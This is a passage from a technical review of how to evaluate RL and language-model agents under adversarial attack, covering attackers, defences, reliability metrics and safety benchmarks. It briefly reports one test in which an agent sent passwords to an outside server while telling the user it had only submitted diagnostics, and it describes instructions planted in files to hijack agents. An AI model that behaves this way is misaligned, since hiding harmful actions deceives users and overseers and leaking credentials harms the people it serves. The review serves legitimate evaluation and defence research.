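Some researchers combine several indicators into one score to get a single ranking. In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) attack simulated self-driving cars and rate each attack by its efficiency,

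$$\mathrm{AE} = \mathrm{CR} \cdot e^{-0.05\,\mathrm{ANA}},$$

where CR is the collision rate and ANA is the average number of attacks, meaning the number of steps at which the attacker interferes. Each additional step lowers the score by about 5%. The attacker could interfere at most four times per episode in the main comparison, so the second factor could lower the score by 18% at most. With this weight, the ranking mostly follows the collision rate.

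A different weight can reverse it. When the victim was a car trained with the algorithm TD3 to merge onto a main road, an attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning caused collisions in 65.5% of episodes with 2.507 attacks on average. A second attacker, VPRL, which had guidance from an imitation of earlier successful attacks, caused collisions in 59.7% with 1.590 attacks. Applying the formula to these averages with other weights gives:

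| Weight per attack | Ordinary attacker | VPRL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The order changes at the weight $\omega^*$ where the two scores are equal:

$$\omega^* = \frac{\ln(0.655/0.597)}{2.507 - 1.590} \approx 0.101.$$

Fan and colleagues call the weight a custom coefficient and set it to 0.05. Doubling it produces a near tie, and any value above 0.101 puts VPRL ahead. The ranking is uncertain even at 0.05, because the ordinary attacker's average number of attacks varied widely across its five training runs (standard deviation 0.73).

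As with Nodari's impact score, the weight should reflect a real chance of detection, and the evaluator should publish the components. Publishing the range of weights over which the ranking holds also helps. The score is the wrong measure for judging the car rather than the attacker, because a car that crashes in 65.5% of attacked episodes is no safer if the attacker needed one more step to cause the crash.

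The car's own return is also a composite. The reward at each step is the car's speed divided by the maximum speed, minus 1 if there is a collision. The penalty equals the reward for one step at full speed. A crash also ends the episode, which removes the reward from any remaining steps, so a crash near the end of a drive reduces the return less than one at the start, even if the injuries are the same.

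### Matching the indicator to the purpose

The companion indicator in the table shows whether the agent achieved a good primary result in a bad way, such as by speeding to earn a high return. Both indicators should come from the same test episodes wherever possible.

| Purpose of the evaluation | Primary indicator | Required companion |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how well an agent does its task | Mean return | Failure rate |
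| Approve an agent for use around people | Upper confidence limit on the failure rate | Share of tasks completed |
| Limit harm that varies in severity | CVaR of cost | Mean return |
| Decide whether an agent can work in new contexts | Failure rate in held-out contexts | Share of tasks completed in the same contexts |
| Find faults to repair | Number of distinct, valid failures | Failure rate in random tests, run separately |
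| Test against an attacker who wants to cause harm | Highest cost or failure rate under any attack tried | Return under the same attack, to judge whether an operator would notice |
| Test against an attacker who wants to stop the task | Lowest return or completion rate under any attack tried | Cost under the same attack, to check that the agent fails safely |
| Test an agent whose reward is unknown | Task failure rate | Separate counts of harm and delay |
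| Compare methods of attack | Failure rate each method causes | Number of steps attacked |

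## Comparing agents and defences across attacks

An evaluator who has chosen an indicator often wants to compare an agent with others in the literature, or to choose between published defences, which are changes to an agent's training or inputs intended to make attacks less harmful. Published figures seldom allow such comparisons. In their October 2025 survey, Wu and colleagues write that the field still lacks a unified standard for evaluating agents under attack. Most studies use their own tasks and attack scenarios, and many focus on performance and neglect safety constraints and the computation required.

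### Two tests of the same defence

WocaR-RL is a defence that trains an extra network to estimate the agent's return under the worst permitted attack, then trains the agent to raise that estimate. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) introduced and tested it. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou tested it again in September 2026 in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*. Both tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with an attacker who falsifies the agent's observations.

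| | 2022 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change per input | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Simulator | Older version, no longer maintained | HalfCheetah-v5 |
| Policy network | With memory | Without memory |
| Code for the defence | The designers' own | Rewritten |
| Learned attackers | 230 | 2,328 |
| Test episodes per attacker | 50 | 1,000 |
| Clean return | 6,032 | 5,666 |
| Worst return under attack | 4,269 | −89 |

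The larger number of attackers may explain much of the difference, but it can't be the only cause. Both tests also covered SA-Reg, which, like SA-PPOL, penalises changes in the agent's behaviour when its observation changes slightly. SA-Reg's worst return rose from 2,512 in 2022 to 3,796 in 2026. Adding attackers cannot raise the worst return of a fixed agent, so the agents, the simulator or the attacks themselves must also have differed.

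Running the new attackers on the 2022 agents would help separate these causes. But according to Andam and colleagues, agents saved with the older code load only with that code and the old simulator.

### Conditions that must match

Two studies that name the same defence may have tested different code. Andam and colleagues found that the original SA-Reg code contains an error in one of its optimisation steps, and that later projects built on this code inherited the error. The WocaR-RL code omits a weighting of important states that its paper describes, and the code for another defence, Radial, uses a different training objective from the published one. A comparison should therefore identify the versions of both the defence code and the simulator.

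The scaling of observations changes what a budget means. Many agents receive each input after the software has subtracted its mean and divided by its standard deviation. If the delivery robot's speed has a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, a budget of 0.15 on the scaled input lets the attacker falsify the speed by 0.3 metres per second, but the same budget on the raw input allows only 0.15. Recomputing the mean and standard deviation on new data also changes the agent's inputs, so these values need to be saved with the policy.

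Two figures are also comparable only if they use the same attack norm and budget, because a ranking at one budget may not hold at another. In tests by Andam and colleagues on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, their own defence, Advis, had a worst return 640 points above SA-Reg's at a budget of 0.05. The lead fell to 250 points at 0.075 and to 37 at 0.1, where it was far smaller than the variation in either result.

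Comparisons also depend on what the attacker can alter. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, distinguish altered observations from altered dynamics. A false observation affects the rest of an episode only if it changes the agent's decision, while altered dynamics can change the next state even when the agent acts as before. For example, a robot that ignores its camera is unaffected by false images but can still slip on ice. Robustness to one kind of attack therefore doesn't establish robustness to the other.

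Attackers with the same access may know different amounts about the agent. SA-RL and PA-AD, two of the learned attackers in this section, falsify observations. SA-RL treats the agent as a black box and learns from the rewards it receives, whereas PA-AD needs to know the agent's network. A defence tested only with SA-RL may look better than one tested with PA-AD because its attacker knew less.

Finally, the agents should have similar clean returns, or the comparison should show both clean return and return under attack. WocaR-RL has a weight that sets how much training emphasises the worst case. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, raising this weight improved the return under attack but lowered the clean return. The same defence can therefore produce agents with different trade-offs, and little can be learned about two methods by comparing an agent tuned for the worst case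 with one tuned for clean return. Plotting worst return against clean return for several settings of each defence would be fairer.

### Why the worst result depends on the search

If $R_i$ is the agent's mean return against attacker $i$, the worst return after $n$ attackers is

$$m_n = \min(R_1, \dots, R_n), \qquad m_{n+1} \le m_n.$$

An agent's worst-case score can only stay the same or fall as the evaluator adds attackers. An agent can therefore look robust because the evaluator didn't search long for attackers that beat it.

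Suppose an agent has a return of 4,000 against 99% of attackers and 0 against the remaining 1%. With 30 randomly chosen attackers, the chance of including at least one that reduces the return to 0 is $1 - 0.99^{30}$, or 26%, so the worst return averages about 2,960 over repeated tests. With 200 attackers, the chance is 87% and the average falls to about 540. The same agent looks more than five times as robust in the smaller test.

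To compare two defences, an evaluator should therefore give each the same search budget, counting both the number of attackers and the training each one receives. If the budgets differ, a curve of worst return against attackers tried makes a comparison possible. Let $R_{(1)} \le \dots \le R_{(M)}$ be the sorted returns from $M$ attackers. The expected worst return from $k$ of them, chosen at random, is

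$$W(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{M-k+1} R_{(i)} \binom{M-i}{k-1} \Big/ \binom{M}{k}.$$

Someone with results from 2,328 attackers can use this formula to estimate what a test with only 100 would have shown. The comparison is valid only if the smaller test uses the same kinds of attacker.

New kinds of attack can lower an agent's worst return much further than earlier ones did. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) introduced SA-RL, which was much stronger than earlier attacks. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) later introduced PA-AD and tested it on agents that already had defences. With the same attack budget, an agent trained with SA-Reg on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, had a return of 2,511 under SA-RL and −1,296 under PA-AD.

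A long search also tends to make the agent's worst return look lower than it is, because each return is estimated from a limited number of episodes. The lowest of 2,328 estimates probably belongs to an attacker whose test episodes happened to go badly for the agent. Running the strongest attacker again on fresh episodes removes this bias.

### A test with 2,328 attackers per agent

Andam and colleagues used three kinds of learned attacker:

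- **Robust SARSA** learns to estimate the future return of each action, then looks for a false observation that leads the agent to a bad one.
- **SA-RL** learns a policy that outputs false observations directly.
- **PA-AD** learns which action would harm the agent most, then computes a false observation that steers the agent towards it.

The strength of each attacker depends on its training settings, such as the learning rate. The researchers used a grid search, which tries every combination of values from fixed lists. They tried 144 combinations for Robust SARSA, 200 for SA-RL and 432 for PA-AD, each with three random seeds, for a total of 2,328 attackers per agent. They report that earlier studies typically used between 30 and about 200, often without publishing the settings they had tried.

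To find out whether a few good settings would be enough, they tested six defences against all 432 PA-AD settings. They selected the strongest 5% for each defence, about 22 settings, and compared the selections using Jaccard similarity, the number of settings in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of 22 that share four settings, for example, have a similarity of 4/40, or 0.1. The overlap between defences was low. An attacker tuned against one defence may therefore be weak against another, and a fixed set of attackers can favour the defences it is weak against.

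The main comparison covered the same six defences. SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA alternate between training the agent and training an attacker, and Radial trains the agent against an upper bound on the loss that an attack could cause. Advis estimates the return under attack by using importance sampling to reweight episodes from ordinary training. The budgets were 0.15 on HalfCheetah, 0.075 on Hopper and 0.05 on Walker2d, a two-legged walker. "Worst" is the lowest return under any of the three kinds of attacker.

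| Defence | HalfCheetah: clean | Worst | Hopper: clean | Worst | Walker2d: clean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 343 | 3,261 | 869 | 6,132 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 1,934 | 3,106 | 615 | 5,781 | 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 | −89 | 3,317 | 596 | 6,403 | 185 |
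| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 | 2,600 | 1,569 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

On HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL had the highest clean return but the lowest worst return. Advis's clean return was about 16% lower than WocaR-RL's, but it still scored 4,111 points under the strongest attack found. An operator would prefer WocaR-RL if they expect no attacks and Advis if they expect a determined attacker.

Using only one kind of attacker would have missed some of the 18 worst returns in the table. Robust SARSA produced ten of them, SA-RL seven and PA-AD one, although more than half of the attackers were PA-AD. In the 2022 tests of WocaR-RL and competing defences, PA-AD had been the strongest attack on nearly every defended agent. The new code computes PA-AD's false observations differently, which may partly explain the change. The choice of attacker can make a large difference. On Walker2d, PA-ATLA's worst return was 4,701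 under SA-RL, 3,737 under PA-AD and 1,624 under Robust SARSA.

### Cost, and grid against random search

Testing the six defences took about 8,292 CPU-hours per environment, or roughly 36 minutes per attacker. This total, almost a year on a single processor core, excludes the search for good training settings for the defences and the extra tests used to choose among them.

Random search, which draws settings at random from the same ranges, may take less computation than grid search. Andam and colleagues tried it with Robust SARSA against PA-ATLA agents, using 7, 14, 28 and 56 settings, compared with 144 in the grid. No random search found a stronger attack than the grid search did, but the results came closer to the grid's as the number of settings rose.

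They prefer the grid for a thorough evaluation because it is reproducible and adds no further randomness. Random search seems a reasonable choice for evaluators who can't run a full grid, provided they publish the ranges, the seed and the number of settings. But the evidence for random search is limited, since the experiment covered only one kind of attacker and one defence.

### Mean, worst case and CVaR over attackers

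An evaluator with thousands of results per agent has to decide how to summarise them. Andam and colleagues ranked five agents by their returns against 432 PA-AD attackers. The agent with the highest mean and median returns had catastrophic returns against some attackers, while a lower-ranked agent had none.

In an invented example, agent X has a return of 4,500 against 420 attackers and 0 against the other 12, while agent Y has a return of 4,000 against all 432. X has the higher mean (4,375) and the higher median (4,500), but anyone who finds the settings of one of those 12 attackers can reduce its return to zero.

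The worst return is the natural summary when the attacker can search as thoroughly as the evaluator. When that assumption is too pessimistic, the evaluator can instead report CVaR over attackers, which is the agent's mean return against the strongest fraction $\alpha$ of them. With 2,328 attackers, CVaR averages the returns against roughly the 23 strongest when $\alpha = 0.01$ and roughly the 233 strongest when $\alpha = 0.1$.

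The ranking of defences can depend on $\alpha$. On Walker2d, Advis had a higher CVaR than SA-Reg for $\alpha$ up to about 0.02, or roughly the 47 strongest attackers, but SA-Reg was ahead for larger values. A few attackers evidently damage SA-Reg badly, but it performs better than Advis against the rest of the tail. Andam and colleagues recommend a small $\alpha$ where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one where performance against a broad set of attacks also matters.

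However, $\alpha$ is a fraction of the attacker settings the evaluator chose, not the probability of a successful attack, because real attackers don't draw from that list at random. Adding attackers that do no damage can improve the result. For agent X, the worst 5% of 432 attackers is 22 attackers with a mean return of about 2,045. If the evaluator adds 432 attackers that do no damage, the worst 5% becomes 43 attackers with a mean of about 3,244, although the agent and its worst return are unchanged. CVaR figures are therefore comparable only when every agent faces the same list of attackers.

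### When researchers test their own defence

Andam and colleagues developed Advis, so they were comparing their own defence with five others. To make the comparison fair, they used the same network size, the same 2 million training steps and the same lists of attacker settings for all six defences, and the code is public.

Some of their choices may still favour Advis. For each defence, they trained agents with many settings, tested the most promising ones against the full set of attackers and reported the best. Using the same attackers to select and score an agent makes the result too optimistic, and more so for a defence with more candidates. The published lists give at least 90 combinations of settings for Advis and between 24 and 72 for SA-Reg and Radial, depending on whether two learning rates varied together.

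The rival defences were also not always tested in their strongest form. The researchers tested each one separately to isolate its contribution, but earlier work often combined SA-ATLA with SA-Reg and a network with memory. In the 2022 comparison, SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA trained on Hopper for 5 million steps rather than 2 million.

These objections matter most where the differences are small. On HalfCheetah, Advis beat Radial by 83 points, but the standard deviations of the two results were 729 and 533. The collapse of WocaR-RL is much too large to be explained by such choices in favour of Advis, although the rewritten code may have contributed to it. An independent group could resolve this by tuning all the defences equally and testing the chosen agents against attackers that were not used to choose them.

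### Attacks that take the defence into account

Some defences leave the policy unchanged and process its observations during use, for example by averaging them or replacing suspicious ones. Testing such a defence requires an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. Otherwise the result shows only that the defence stops attackers who don't know about it.

Suppose the delivery robot averages its last three position readings. An attacker who doesn't know this might shift the readings by +1, −1 and +1 metres on successive steps, which shifts the average by only a third of a metre. An attacker who does know would use the same budget to shift every reading by +1 metre, which shifts the average by a full metre.

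*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) argues that a convincing claim of robustness for an image classifier needs a strong adaptive evaluation. It examines thirteen published defences, looks for reasons each might fail, and develops attacks specifically for each one. It doesn't deny that the underlying techniques may have merit.

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) tested a defence that detects false observations and tries to restore the true ones. It used attackers who did not know about the defence, and adaptive attackers who had access to it and tried to fool the detector, the restoring step and the policy together. Some returns were higher under the adaptive attack, so knowing about a defence doesn't guarantee a better attack. An evaluator should run both kinds of attack and report the lower return.

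A learned black-box attacker such as SA-RL is a convenient way to do this. If the evaluator treats the policy and its defence as a single agent, the attacker can learn to get past both from the rewards alone. Defences that act only during training, such as WocaR-RL, need no special setup, because their effects are already part of the finished agent that the attacker trains against. The attacker's settings still need tuning for that agent.

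### What RoAd-RL tested

*RoAd-RL*, published in June 2026, is an attempt at the common standard the field lacks. It tested six agents under four attack conditions (three attacks and a clean run) with eight defence options, for a total of 192 configurations and 115,200 episodes. The eighth option is presumably no defence, since the library implements seven defences. The published results cover only six defences and the undefended agents.

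The library has four groups of metrics:

- **Return:** mean and median return, and the normalised drop.
- **Risk:** CVaR and the return in the worst percentiles.
- **Safety:** how often episodes end early, and violations specific to the environment.
- **Robustness:** area under the performance-against-budget curve, and sensitivity to changes in the observation.

The published comparison uses only the area under the curve, so it doesn't show whether any defence prevented crashes. In this extract, a value of 1 means that the agent, on average, kept the return it earned with no attack and no defence.

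| Agent and task | Attack | No defence | Moving average | Rounded inputs | Outlier clipping | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, spacecraft landing | One-step | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| SAC, spacecraft landing | Ten-step | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| DQN, driving | One-step | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.933 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| SAC, driving | Ten-step | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

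Several defences did more damage than the attacks. Without a defence, the SAC driving agent lost nothing under attack, but the detector, which replaces suspicious observations with earlier ones, cut its score to 0.170. With the detector, the DQN landing agent's score barely changed across the three attacks (−2.018 to −2.027), which suggests that the detector itself caused the harm. The moving average almost halved the SAC driving agent's score, although the paper's summary describes this defence as consistently strong.

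The attacks in *RoAd-RL* do not adapt to the defences. The software first attacks the observation, then applies the defence and passes the result to the policy. The attack can use the policy's network but receives no information about the defence, so it changes the observation as if there were no defence. The moving average's improvement from 0.590 to 0.752 is therefore evidence of protection only against attackers who don't know about the averaging, and an adaptive attacker might remove some or all of that improvement. The evidence against the harmful defences is more reliable, because a stronger attack could only make their worst results worse.

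### A results matrix

A table with one row per agent and one column per attack lets readers make their own comparisons. The figures here are mean returns on Ant from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, with a budget of 0.15. The last column gives the lowest value in each row.

| Agent | Clean | Random noise | Largest action change | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
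| No defence | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 | −2,580 |
| SA-Reg | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 | −1,296 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,359 | 5,366 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 5,496 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 | 2,986 |

The clean column shows how much each defence lowers the return when there is no attack. SA-Reg lowered it by about a quarter and PA-ATLA by only 4%. For a defence that processes observations, this column should report the return from clean episodes with the defence switched on.

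The random-noise column uses the same budget as the attacks but involves no search. Noise reduced the undefended agent's return by only 7%, so the much larger losses under the learned attacks come from how the attacker chose the changes, not from their size alone.

Random noise also helps evaluators check the attackers. If a learned attacker does little more damage than noise, the evaluator should suspect that the attacker is weak before concluding that the agent is robust. In the Atari game Pong, an undefended DQN agent scored 21 without an attack, 21 with random noise and 20 under SA-RL, but PA-AD reduced its score to −21, the lowest possible. SA-RL had failed to learn a good attack from images in the training time it was given.

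Averaging an agent's returns across attacks can hide a very low return under one of them. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* ranks agents by their average return over the five attack columns, including random noise. SA-Reg's average on Ant is 2,855, although one attack reduced its return to −1,296. On Walker2d, SA-Reg has a higher average than SA-ATLA (3,259 against 3,178). Without the random-noise column, SA-ATLA has the higher average (2,991 against 2,857). SA-ATLA's worst return is also higher (1,224 against 1,042).

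Each attack column should list the attacker's knowledge, the number of attackers tried and the training each one received. Defences that process observations need another column for an adaptive attack. If the agent has a cost budget, the evaluator needs a second matrix for cost, with the same rows and columns.

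## Applying the indicators to language-model agents

Many current agents are language models that act through software tools. Developers train them first on large amounts of text and then partly by reinforcement learning. An airline's refund agent, for example, might read a customer's message, look up the booking and call a tool that returns the money.

An evaluator of a language-model agent usually has no access to the reward used in training, so they cannot compute a return. They test the agent on a list of tasks and treat each attempt at a task as an episode. They decide whether an attempt failed from the record of the agent's messages and tool calls, often with the help of another language model.

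Identical requests can also give different results. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) configured the models to always pick their most likely output where the settings allowed it. They attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding differences and changing load on the provider's servers, which an outside evaluator can't control.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

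Evaluators deal with this variation by running each task several times. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compares three indicators. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the agent succeeds in one attempt at a given task, and suppose attempts are independent.

| Indicator | Meaning | Value for one task |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Success in a single attempt | $\rho$ |
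| pass@k | At least one success in $k$ attempts | $1-(1-\rho)^k$ |
| pass^k | Success in all $k$ attempts | $\rho^k$ |

If the agent succeeded in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, an unbiased estimate of pass^k for that task is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

Suppose agent A succeeds in 80% of attempts at every task, while agent B always succeeds at 80% of the tasks and never at the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 80%. A's chance of succeeding in all five attempts at a task (pass^5) is 33%, and its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@5) is almost 100%. B scores 80% on both. An airline could use B safely if it knew which requests to send to a person, but A might fail on any request.

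Language-model agents with similar average success rates can differ in how consistently they complete a task. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, with three runs per task. Qwen3.7-Max succeeded in 58.9% of runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 59.4%, but Qwen3.7-Max succeeded in all three runs on 50.7% of tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 42.5%. When agents are compared on a single run, the choice of run can also change which one scores higher. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) studies agents that diagnose software faults. One agent solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases in three passes, while another solved between 66% and 71%.

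More attempts do not make up for having few tasks. With $M$ tasks drawn at random from a larger population and $N$ attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average success rate as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right),$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of $\rho$ across tasks. Take a population in which the agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the others. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points for one attempt each and 3.2 points for five, and no number of attempts brings it below 2.6. Spending the same 500 attempts on 500 different tasks gives 2.1 points. Repetition is still necessary for pass^k, which a single attempt per task can't estimate.

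The useful measure of safety is the share of tasks with no violation in any attempt, because a safe second attempt does not help a customer whose secret leaked in the first. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 110 harmless office requests that could easily lead to harm, such as scheduling a meeting about a resignation that is still confidential. GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five attempts on 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 9.1%. If one safe attempt in five is enough, DeepSeek overtakes Gemini, 51.8% to 46.4%, but the difference is six tasks and could be chance.

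These percentages aren't failure rates for ordinary office work, because the benchmark resembles a failure search. Li and colleagues started from tasks on which another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had acted unsafely in at least two of three runs. They also count an attempt as safe if the agent stops and asks the user for a decision, so an agent that always asked would score 100% without completing any tasks.

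### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues propose a broader set of indicators, which they derived from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Agreement between successes and failures across runs of a task |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
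| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that must change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Success rate with faults divided by the normal rate, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
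| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a success had a higher stated confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation |
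| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the mean severity weight, over tasks with a violation |

The February 2026 preprint covered 14 models released over 18 months. A later version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 15 models released over 24 months. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The other 24 of the original 50 airline tasks were excluded because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys.

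Accuracy rose steadily over the period, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved in another run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA, which limits the practical benefit of better calibration. An agent that states 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help a user decide which answers to check.

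Two details may weaken the evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues left safety, which improved clearly, out of the overall score because they did not want an average to hide rare severe failures. Also, two of the three robustness measures were already close to 1 for most models, so they had little room to rise.

The fault test may also have been too easy. The software assigned faults to 20% of tool calls, but the published pseudocode then retries each of these calls up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only $0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 2.1\%$ of calls would reach the agent as faults. In a task with ten calls, the agent would see no faults in about four runs out of five.

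The consistency scores need care too. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. The later version acknowledges a mistake in the preprint's calculation, which for each task was

$$1 - \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)},$$

with $\hat p$ the success rate over $K$ runs and $\hat\sigma^2$ the sample variance. For yes-or-no outcomes, $\hat\sigma^2$ always equals $\hat p(1-\hat p)\,K/(K-1)$. With five runs, every task with mixed results therefore scores −0.25, whether the agent succeeded once or four times, and every task with uniform results scores 1. The later version still finds low consistency in all models, but the range of 30% to 75% shouldn't serve as a reference. Any such score also rewards an agent that always fails, so it needs the success rate beside it.

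Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge in the post that reliability could be improving quickly even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. Extending the trend as a straight line would give perfect reliability within three years. They doubt the trend will continue, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The newest model they tested dates from May 2026, so the results don't cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

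The two safety measures are the share of tasks with a violation and the mean severity weight of those violations, which are analogous to a robot's violation rate and cost magnitude. Each task counts only its worst violation, which has a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Multiplying the two measures gives a risk score, which can hide rare severe violations. An agent with nine low-severity violations and one high-severity violation in 100 tasks has a risk of $0.10 \times 0.325 = 0.0325$, the same as an agent with 13 low-severity violations and nothing worse. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review that builds on the four dimensions, reports that agents commonly have mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. A report should therefore count severe violations separately. The review also recommends measuring how well an agent recovers from errors.

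### Security tests on an agent's tools and memory

*ASEval* (Ma, Du et al., 2026) tested 11 language models as agents on OpenClaw, a program that lets a model run commands, edit files and keep a memory between sessions. It ran each test three times and reported a risk trigger rate, the share of tests in which the agent carried out the harmful action in at least $k$ of the three runs. One set of tests used attacks developed for chatbots, and the other used attacks specific to agents, such as planting instructions in a file or spreading a harmful script over several messages.

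| Share of tests triggered, averaged over 11 agents | Chatbot techniques | Agent-specific techniques |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three runs | 22.9% | 47.4% |
| At least two runs | 14.6% | 34.1% |
| All three runs | 8.9% | 21.8% |

Ma and colleagues label the first row RTR@1, which readers could mistake for the rate in a single run. The single-run rate is the average of the three rows, or 15.5% for chatbot techniques and 34.4% for agent-specific ones. The rate is much higher for agent-specific techniques on either measure, so testing only the chat window would miss much of the risk. But the two sets contain different tests, and a different mix of risks may explain part of the difference.

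An agent that does nothing would also have a low trigger rate, so Ma and colleagues also ran 742 harmless conversations. GPT-5.4 had the lowest trigger rate with agent-specific techniques (15.2%) and completed 85.0% of the harmless tasks. Many operators would prefer GLM-5.1, which had a trigger rate of 16.7% but completed 94.6%. These conversations contained no attack, so the completion rate doesn't show whether an agent finishes its task while resisting one.

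### Language models as test oracles

A simulator can report a collision directly, but identifying a language-model agent's failure requires judging a long record of its actions. The agent's own reply is unreliable evidence. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, the agent reported only that it had submitted diagnostics, although its tool calls had sent passwords to an outside server. Ma and colleagues therefore use a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the test oracle. It reads the whole record and must find evidence of a harmful action to report a failure.

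They checked this judge on 200 records, which people labelled without seeing its verdicts. People found the target harm in 50 records. The judge missed two of those and wrongly flagged five of the other 150, or 3.3%. Errors of this size hardly matter for a trigger rate of 34%, but when failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. If a judge flags 3.3% of harmless runs, an agent that never fails appears to fail in 3.3% of its runs. GPT-5.4's single-run rate with chatbot techniques was 2.2%, or 53 flagged runs out of 2,358. The judge's false-alarm rate must have been lower there than in the sample, but nobody can tell from the 2.2% alone how many of the 53 were real failures. Reading all 53 by hand would take little time.

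False alarms also build up over repeated attempts. If they occur independently in 3.3% of runs, a perfectly safe agent would pass all five attempts on only about 84% of tasks.

The way people check a judge affects the result. Li and colleagues' judge agreed with the majority of three reviewers on 90.0% of 300 records, but the reviewers had seen its verdicts, which may have swayed them. Repeating the judgement is a weaker check still, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), each of three judges gave the same verdict in all three runs on 86.6% to 98.8% of samples, depending on the judge and the question.

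Rabanser and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to judge safety, and they list human validation as future work. Their severity scale is also inconsistent. They instruct the judge to rate exposure of personal data as "high" severity, with a score of 6 to 8, but their calculation counts scores in that range as medium and gives them half weight.

### Noise floors

With a simulated robot, an evaluator can pair each attacked episode with an otherwise identical clean one. This isn't possible with a language-model agent when identical requests give different results, so a failure under attack might have happened anyway. The evaluator can instead rerun the unchanged request many times to measure how often it fails without an attack, a rate called the noise floor.

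*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the model Jev makes wrong decisions when its input is unchanged. Jev returns a decision, such as a probability or one of several options, instead of text. It uses no tools, but web services act on its decisions, for example to block dangerous requests. Four of 2,388 unchanged calls gave a wrong decision, a noise floor of 0.17%. Attacks turned 46.3% of correct decisions into wrong ones, so ordinary inconsistency explains almost none of their success. The noise floor is low partly because most of the reference answers were Jev's own stable answers from ten earlier runs.

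Tool-using agents can be far less consistent. In *AeroCopilotBench*, 30.6% of model-task pairs had both successes and failures in three runs. Suppose the refund agent fails at random in 20% of attempts at every task. A tester selects the tasks it passed once, attacks the agent on those tasks and sees it fail 28% of them. It would have failed 20% on a second try without any attack, so the attack added eight percentage points. Reporting an attack success rate of 28% would greatly exaggerate the attack's effect.

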